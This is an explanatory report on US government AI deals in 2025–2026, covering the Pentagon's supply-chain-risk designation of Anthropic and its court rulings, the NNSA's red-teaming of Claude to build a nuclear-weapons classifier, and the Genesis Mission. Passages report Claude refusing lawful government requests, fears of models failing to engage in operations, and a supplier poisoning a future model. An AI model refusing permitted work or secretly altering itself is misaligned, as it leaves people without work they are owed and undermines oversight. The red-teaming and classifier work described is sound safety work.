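OpenAI's arrangement partly addresses the employees' objection, because the company can monitor some of what happens through its filters and cleared staff. But staff who saw a misuse could not lawfully describe it to the public or to colleagues without clearance, and filters process requests without information about what the answers are for. Under the reported terms, Google would also have to help loosen its filters if the government asked.

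Refusing all classified work would keep Google's models out of harmful operations, but it would not prevent those operations, because the department has other suppliers. The employees' strategy would work better if several companies refused together, because fewer suppliers would have more bargaining power. Google's decision made a joint refusal less likely.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had publicly criticised the contract for giving the company no veto, later resigned. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted Google would not cave in, and that the company never evaluated a framework he had proposed. In October, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that two researchers had left and, citing the BBC, that other staff had also left or were preparing to.

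## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The Defense Department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to firms with links to hostile states. The department relied on two laws, so two courts reviewed its decision, and they reached opposite results.

### Two exceptions

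US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with a looser usage policy than the public one. The Claude Gov policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

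The limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could not see what users asked Claude Gov on the department's systems or block their requests. The software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. It would probably have learned of a breach only if someone in the department or at a contractor had told it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon insisted that it and its contractors be free to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged drafts by email from December until early March.

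Amodei objected to surveillance because he thought AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a use could be lawful and still do what the law was meant to prevent. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The objection to surveillance gets stronger as models become more capable. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably, an objection that should weaken as models improve. He wrote in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

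Relations worsened after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Scientific American, the Wall Street Journal reported that the forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation during a conversation with a software vendor. He did not say whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else, and the judgment does not name the operation. Before the department took any action against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

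### The ultimatum

Defense secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Hegseth did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure, according to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

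On 26 February, Amodei publicly rejected the department's terms in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to them. He wrote that he believed in "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States" and accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that some uses of AI were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

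At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted that Anthropic had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the department and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies that depended on Claude, including the Defense Department, had six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

A little over an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that military suppliers could not use Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

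Civilian agencies began obeying Trump's post within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, withdrew Claude from its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The State Department sent staff a message telling them to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", citing the president. The agency that looks after US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders the following week.

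On 28 February OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks, which allows use for all lawful purposes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed to have secured the guarantees that Anthropic had failed to get, but through OpenAI's own controls rather than binding contract terms, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called these controls "safety theater" and some of what OpenAI and the department had said about them "straight up lies". OpenAI lost a prominent executive and received a protest letter from employees, and uninstalls of its app rose by nearly 300 per cent.

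The legal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March that set out why Anthropic was a risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

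### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Under this Korean War statute, the president can require a company to accept and prioritize orders that he considers necessary for national defence. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and the government pays for what it takes.

Hegseth could have asked for several things. Ordering Anthropic to keep supplying the existing Claude Gov would have been the most conventional, because the company already sold it to the department.

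An order to supply it without the two exceptions would have been legally more doubtful. The regulations under the Act allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic would have argued that its usage policy is one of those terms. The department would have replied that the rule covers terms like price and payment, and that a supplier could otherwise escape the Act by writing its objections into its standard contract.

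An order to retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests would be even harder to justify under the Act. A supplier may also reject an order for a product it does not sell or a service it does not perform, and Anthropic does not sell a version of Claude without its trained restraints. However, it does train special models for national security customers, so the department could argue that retraining is one of Anthropic's normal services. The government has also used the Act before to order a product that a company does not normally make. In March 2020, Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators, though the company was already preparing to make them. Anthropic might also have argued that the Constitution bars the government from forcing it to write a model's values. No court has decided any of these points.

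The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* argues that such an order would probably not have survived in court and was even less likely to give the department what it wanted. The second point is better founded, because retraining needs skilled researchers, who would have been working against their will. The department would have been forcing a company it saw as a sabotage risk to write its software, and it would have struggled to tell whether the work had been done well.

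Retraining may also have been unnecessary. Anthropic's two exceptions for Claude Gov were contract terms, so new terms could have removed them without changing the model. Retraining would have mattered only if Anthropic's training had also led Claude to decline such tasks, which became the main issue in Washington.

### The two supply-chain laws

Congress passed the law now known as 10 U.S.C. 3252, or section 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could tamper with military computer systems. The defense secretary can use it to exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage such a system, maliciously plant unwanted functions in it, or otherwise subvert it.

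The secretary must first consult his procurement officials. He must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered and why he rejected them. The department's own rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) has a wider definition. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, make malicious additions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. The definition does not mention an "adversary". The secretary must still find that there is a significant risk, that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. He must normally give the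 supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting, but he can act first if he finds an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth did.

Neither law let Hegseth ban Anthropic from the whole government on his own. Section 3252 applies only to the Defense Department. According to Lawfare, a government-wide ban under FASCSA requires separate orders from the defense secretary, the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, after a joint review and 30 days' notice.

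According to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), a supplier challenging a FASCSA exclusion must petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic did so on 9 March. It also sued in California that day over the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's order to contractors and Trump's order to agencies.

### The judgment in California

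Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures temporarily on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August.

She first rejected the idea that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a mission. Michael's memo had warned that the company might disable or alter the model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic submitted evidence that a delivered model is static, that the company cannot access it or shut it down, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before they install it. The government offered nothing to contradict this, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

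Lin answered that many software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other opaque AI models. She concluded that the only difference between Anthropic and other suppliers was that Anthropic had asked questions and explained its refusal in public, and that being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier an adversary.

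The department had also skipped required steps. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. The department did not discuss any less intrusive measure in the file or in the letters to Congress. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The department had accepted the same usage limits for two years without calling them a danger. Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also held that the government should have told Anthropic of its concerns and heard its reply before acting, since a short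 explanation of how Claude works would have corrected the memo's main error.

Lin's ruling does not oblige the department to buy Claude, and she repeatedly noted that it can choose another supplier. This is her simplest argument against the designation, because a customer who distrusts a product can stop using it. The department replied that ending its own contract would leave Claude in other contractors' products. Lin pointed out that the memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontractors. However, the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf products, which may include the commercial version of Claude. The department's concern about subcontractors was therefore more serious than she allowed, though the department could have addressed it by specifying in its contracts which models suppliers may use.

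### The judgment in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

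On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. (Trump appointed both. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and George H. W. Bush appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.)

The majority required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which does not require bad intent. Under this definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains it to decline certain tasks.

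Two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority that the risk was real. Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from carrying out some government users' requests, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude would "fail to engage".

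Henderson thought the majority had read the law far too broadly. She argued that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats like foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The table sets the two judgments side by side.

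| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Claude's refusals | They came from the public version at a health agency, and Anthropic resolved them | They show that trained restrictions can stop government work |
| Question about a military operation | One executive's remark, which led to no action | A reason to doubt that Claude would perform when needed |
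| Control after delivery | Anthropic has none | Anthropic trains the model and can supply new versions, which is enough |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The department acted because of a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Outcome | Designation, contractor boycott and government-wide ban unlawful | Exclusion from the department's systems and contract work stands |

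Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. Steptoe notes that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. The majority's and Lin's findings about control also conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic cannot switch off a Claude Gov model it has already delivered but can train the next version to decline certain tasks.

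The judges' views on free speech do conflict, because they were considering the same events. The timing supports the majority, since Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to a contract term. But the memo counts press interviews as a security risk, which an official who cared only about the contract had no reason to do, and this supports Lin. Most plausibly, the department acted because of the contract, and the publicity made its response more severe.

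The majority's case for urgency is less convincing. The judges in the majority noted that war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. But Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, which covered the start of that war. His order seems inconsistent with the view that Claude was too dangerous for the department to spend 30 days hearing the company's side.

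For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department, while the rest of the government may use Claude. But by mid-October the department had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, a step Steptoe considers necessary to apply the ban broadly.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. The company argues in its petition that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

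Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives examples of how far the ruling might extend. A logistics company might refuse to send its staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider might warn that it will cut off a customer who does not pay. Either could disrupt an operation without meaning any harm. The secretary would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would work, but this requirement offers little protection if courts accept his findings without evidence that he considered milder measures.

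Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition on 20 October. They had served in administrations of both parties, though the best known, including Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, held their top posts under Democratic presidents. They objected that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal finding and wrote that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext", as MeriTalk reported.

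The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with a ruling under which any supplier's design choices can count as manipulation. News outlets had reported no decision on the petition by early December. Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but a dissent and a conflicting judgment in another court improve Anthropic's chances.

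### Whether a supplier can veto an operation

The department's safety argument is that soldiers need reliable tools. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. If a model stops during an air defence engagement, people may die while the crew looks for the cause.

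The best evidence for this argument is Michael's declaration to the California court. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. No commander under attack could wait for that call. Anthropic would have had the power to refuse at least those uses, however it described that power.

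But the power covered only those uses. A commander who knows that Claude may not control autonomous weapons can plan to use something else for them, much as pilots plan around an aircraft's range. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Borderline cases are harder, because neither "mass surveillance" nor "fully autonomous" has a precise meaning. An officer might reasonably hesitate over one, and the executive's question about an operation was a small example of the friction that can follow. More precise definitions would have reduced that risk while keeping the limits.

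The evidence that Claude refuses lawful government work is thin. The best-documented refusals happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the commercial version of Claude declined some researchers' prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Caution about dangerous germs is reasonable in a public model, so these refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for customers with other needs and which the Pentagon tests on its intended tasks. Neither court appears to have had evidence of a refusal in combat. Such a case could be secret, but the Pentagon had every reason to tell the judges about it, in a closed session if necessary.

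The judges' worry about unpredictability also supports Anthropic's position, since an unpredictable model might fire when it shouldn't as well as refuse to fire when it should. Amodei wanted to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons because it makes mistakes, and a mistaken attack can lead to deaths just as a refusal can. The department may be right that commanders, not suppliers, should weigh those risks. But commanders would then need to know what the supplier knows about the model's failures, and a supplier that expects to be punished for raising doubts is less likely to volunteer them.

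Signing the contract would not have made Claude more obedient either, because a contract that permits all lawful uses does not change the model's weights. In the California case, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", so by their account that risk would have remained after a deal.

The department accepted much more technical control from OpenAI than from Anthropic. OpenAI's cloud filters can block a request immediately, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. If "manipulate" means "arrange, operate, or control", OpenAI's filters fit the word better than anything Anthropic had on the department's systems. The department can answer that OpenAI has less reason to interfere because it has agreed to the use of its models for all lawful purposes. But that is an argument about trust, and by making it the department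 would concede that the technical ability to stop an operation was not what set Anthropic apart.

### What other suppliers learn

Anthropic and its supporters argue that the designation gives every AI company a reason to drop its safeguards. The 17 former officials wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers.

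Companies now have more to lose by insisting on their limits. Before February 2026, a company that did so risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the combined measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone, at least ten times that amount. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's estimate includes the contractor boycott and the government-wide ban, which Lin has since struck down. The remaining penalty is smaller but still goes well beyond a lost contract, because it affects Anthropic's sales to other defence contractors.

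It is less clear that companies have responded to this incentive. The agreements that Google and others made in April and May seem to have weaker limits than Anthropic wanted. Yet Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, they were willing to accept such terms before anyone had been punished, so the designation cannot have changed their minds. It may have stopped them from asking for stricter limits later, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell.

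Customers and employees, however, can push a supplier towards stricter limits even while the government pushes it towards looser ones. OpenAI, for example, added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans after the public backlash against its deal. That pressure works best on a company with a large consumer business and on terms that the public can read, so it would have little effect on a safeguard inside a classified model.

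The Argument predicted that AI companies would conclude they should never work with the military, since Anthropic got into trouble only because it had offered its help. So far, the leading companies have not reacted this way. The May agreements suggest that suppliers preferred complying to withdrawing, at least while other companies were ready to replace them.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may affect how companies build safeguards as well as how many they keep. The court treated restrictions trained into the model as the source of the risk, so a cautious supplier might put its limits only in the contract, where they are harder to enforce.

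### The government's interest in Mythos

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss "opportunities for collaboration". Lin cited news reports from around that time saying that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for wider use.

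The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model within weeks of the department calling the company an unacceptable threat. Lin saw this as proof that officials did not really fear sabotage, and she was probably right. A saboteur could do great damage with a tool that searches government software for weaknesses, for instance by having it overlook a few.

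The D.C. Circuit majority was unmoved by the government's continued work with Anthropic, which it described as limited. This is defensible on the majority's own theory. If the concern is that Claude might refuse at a bad moment, the harm from a refusal depends on the task. An analyst whose model declines to examine a piece of code can try another model later, but an air defence crew cannot. The department could therefore want Mythos for finding software flaws and, without contradiction, want Claude kept away from weapons.

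That position, however, supports a narrower exclusion than the one Hegseth chose. He could have kept Claude out of weapons and combat systems and allowed it for cyber defence, logistics and office work, where a refusal does little harm. This would also have kept a useful defensive tool, whose loss the 17 former officials had warned about. Both laws required him to consider such a measure, and Lin found no sign in the department's file that he had. A ban limited to weapons would have come close to what Anthropic was asking for, since the company did not want Claude to control weapons.

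## The Energy Department's laboratories and AI companies

Anthropic is excluded from defence contracts but is still a partner of the US Energy Department. The department owns 17 national laboratories and hires contractors to run most of them, as the Army did in the Manhattan Project. It has secret knowledge about nuclear weapons that AI companies lack, as well as large computers on guarded sites, and the companies provide the models.

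### Why Anthropic could not test alone

To find out whether a model could help someone build a bomb, testers ask it dangerous questions and compare its answers with the correct ones. For nuclear weapons, the correct answers are secret, but the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has them. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) describes the NNSA as the semi-autonomous agency in charge of maintaining the US stockpile.

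Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the government treats nuclear weapon designs as classified from the moment they are produced, even if a private person worked them out from public sources. An Anthropic employee who got a working design from Claude might therefore have information he had no right to possess. Without a security clearance, he also could not find out whether the design would work. A retired weapons designer could recognise a correct answer, but could not lawfully tell uncleared colleagues which answer it was.

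Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, questioning it as a malicious user might.

### From secret tests to a classifier

The NNSA used what it learned to write a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a conversation about building weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it. Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

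The NNSA could not share secrets, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated synthetic ones to test the classifier. It generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and tried again.

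Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. If every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. With no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

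### Rare questions and false alarms

Very few people who ask about nuclear physics want a bomb, so even a false-alarm rate of 3.6 per cent can mean that most flagged conversations are harmless. In an invented example, the classifier checks a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. At the reported detection rate, it would catch about 95 of them. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

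| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 36,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

Perfect detection would catch only five more harmful conversations. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would spare reviewers 9,900 false alarms, which would do far more to make the alarms practical to act on. If Anthropic automatically blocked every flagged conversation, the higher rate would block harmless conversations with students and engineers.

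Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, where it did raise false alarms. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these conversations as harmless. In the example above, a second check that dismissed 99 in 100 false alarms would reduce 10,000 to 100. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is mildly encouraging, though testers who ask deliberately alarming questions are probably easier to catch than a patient spy.

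### Whether outsiders can check it

Critics object that the public has to take all this on trust. The indicator list and test prompts are not public, and Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations when it announced the classifier. Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in 2025 that if red-teamers got no weapons knowledge out of Claude, it might never have learned any. The failed attempts would then be poor evidence that the red-teamers had asked the right questions, and a poor basis for a classifier.

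Anthropic replied that it builds such systems to prepare for future risks, so the case for the classifier does not depend on Claude being dangerous today. A bomb-maker could also use a published list to learn which phrases to avoid. And an outside agency, the only one that knows the answers, did check the tool. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that they could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

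The reply justifies keeping the list secret, but not withholding the number of harmless prompts, the error rates on real traffic or the date of the last retest, none of which would help anyone build a weapon. The NNSA is independent of Anthropic, but it helped make the tool it was checking.

The arrangement also depends on the two sides staying on good terms. The NNSA issued stop-work orders after Trump's ban on Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic can keep running a classifier it already has, but without the NNSA's help, nobody at the company could tell whether a new model's answers about weapons are right.

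### OpenAI's models on Venado

The government shared some of its knowledge with a company through the classifier, and it received a company's model at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico.

OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, would share the model. OpenAI said its uses would include basic science, treatments for disease, cybersecurity, protecting the power grid, and nuclear security, by which it meant reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

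OpenAI promised to review uses selectively and to have researchers with security clearances advise on safety. Los Alamos runs the Venado supercomputer, so OpenAI has less technical control there than under its later cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon, and depends more on what the scientists tell it. This limited control is less worrying than it would be in combat, because weapons scientists usually have time to check a model's answer against a simulation or an experiment before anyone acts on it, although that helps only when they doubt the answer enough to check it.

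### The Genesis Mission

Trump extended this kind of cooperation to all 17 laboratories with an executive order on 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He told the energy secretary to build the American Science and Security Platform, which is to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services with federal datasets, scientific models, AI agents and robotic laboratories. An agent could, for example, propose and simulate a new alloy, have a robot make and measure a sample, and use the result to choose the next alloy to test.

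The Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025. The list in Almeida (2026), *DOE Recruits 24 AI Giants for Genesis Mission, From OpenAI to NVIDIA*, includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the four companies with Pentagon agreements from July 2025, but not Meta. In February 2026 the department added a consortium with working groups on subjects such as model reliability and members' handling of data, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*.

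The order gave the department until 21 August 2026 to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. In July the department showed a video in which researchers choose a company's model through a "Model Access Gateway", generate a key and start work without waiting for procurement. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that some of the audience were a little disappointed to see a recording. A recording is weak evidence that the platform was ready for thousands of users, though laboratory staff described real progress on a single login for all partners, which had been both an administrative and a technical problem.

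By November 2026 the department had chosen 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, wants to double the productivity of US research spending, which is roughly $1 trillion a year, within a decade. He and the laboratory directors declined to define success by any single result. That is reasonable for a programme that covers both fusion and childhood cancer, but it will make failure hard to recognise.

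### What the companies pledged

On 8 October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, a figure given in the White House fact sheet *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The other six promised between $50 million and $100 million each.

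The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the companies pledged computing credits and software tools, not cash, and that the fact sheet does not give the period, the split between agencies or the method of valuation. A credit valued at list price costs the company less than its face value, and an unused credit costs it almost nothing.

The totals also do not add up. The Department of Energy announced more than $800 million of partner commitments in July. October's $2.4 billion would bring the total to more than $3.2 billion, but Gil put it at $2.5 billion in November. Either the October figure repeats earlier pledges or the department counts them differently.

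OpenAI's pledge to the government equals the most it could earn under its July 2025 Pentagon agreement. The companies expect something in return. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes an executive who described the sequence as an investment, an opportunity cost, "and then the revenue will flow". A laboratory that builds its methods around one company's free model will probably pay for that model when the credits run out. Research teams usually keep ownership of their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them.

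### Safety and security terms

Trump's order is much more detailed about security than about safety. To guard against theft and spying, the energy secretary must follow the rules on classified information and cybersecurity, protect the supply chain, and vet outside users to "the highest standards". To limit commercial disputes, he must also write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and set policies on who owns discoveries from AI-directed experiments.

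They do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous knowledge, as the NNSA tested Claude, before offering it to researchers. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the order a timely opportunity to modernise oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends. It says such research comes up routinely in biotechnology. In July the administration announced plans for robotic laboratories that scientists could run from anywhere in the country. Someone with a stolen login could use one to experiment on a pathogen.

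The secretary must report to the president every year, with the first report due by 24 November 2026. The order lists topics for the report, including the platform's status, the number and training of its users, scientific results and partnerships with companies. It does not require a copy for Congress, and it does not mention accidents, misuse or failed safety tests. The secretary may report these problems anyway, but would have little reason to do so if under pressure to show progress.

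Individual projects can be stricter. Genesis-Science-1 is a model for scientific computing that the start-up Arcee AI (2026) is developing with the laboratories. People must approve its decisions on safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and a surrounding system records every step. The model does not have blanket access to the department's computers.

But Arcee plans to publish the model's weights, and anyone who downloads them will be able to run the model without the approvals or the records. The main safeguard on their use is the department's review of scientific material before Arcee may train on it. That review can keep secret documents out of the training data, but it is less likely to stop a capable model from combining individually harmless documents into something dangerous.

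### National project or science programme

Trump wrote in the order that the task required an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He described it as part of a race for global dominance in AI and promised a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". According to McKenzie (2025), officials also compared its scale to that of the Apollo programme.

Military involvement in the Genesis Mission is growing. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the National Nuclear Security Administration's role as classified AI development, data management and advanced models.

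The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 research challenges, three of which involve the NNSA. In one, the NNSA and the Defense Department will use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. Faster design is an improvement if the tests stay as rigorous. Shortening certification is riskier, because an agent that helps design a part and then helps approve it would weaken the separation of duties that served the Navy's submarines well.

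Most of the other challenges are ordinary science and engineering, such as finding causes of chronic disease, planning the electricity grid and analysing data from space telescopes. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects chosen in July, laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to GovCon Wire. But FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that the project teams included more companies than universities, laboratories or non-profits.

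Some of the work began long before the order. Staff at SLAC, a particle physics laboratory in California, had been building AI into their programmes for a decade, according to AZoM's *DOE Genesis Mission Accelerates Scientific Breakthroughs Using Artificial Intelligence*. They need it because the new Rubin Observatory will send out about seven million alerts of changes in the sky each night, far more than astronomers could look through.

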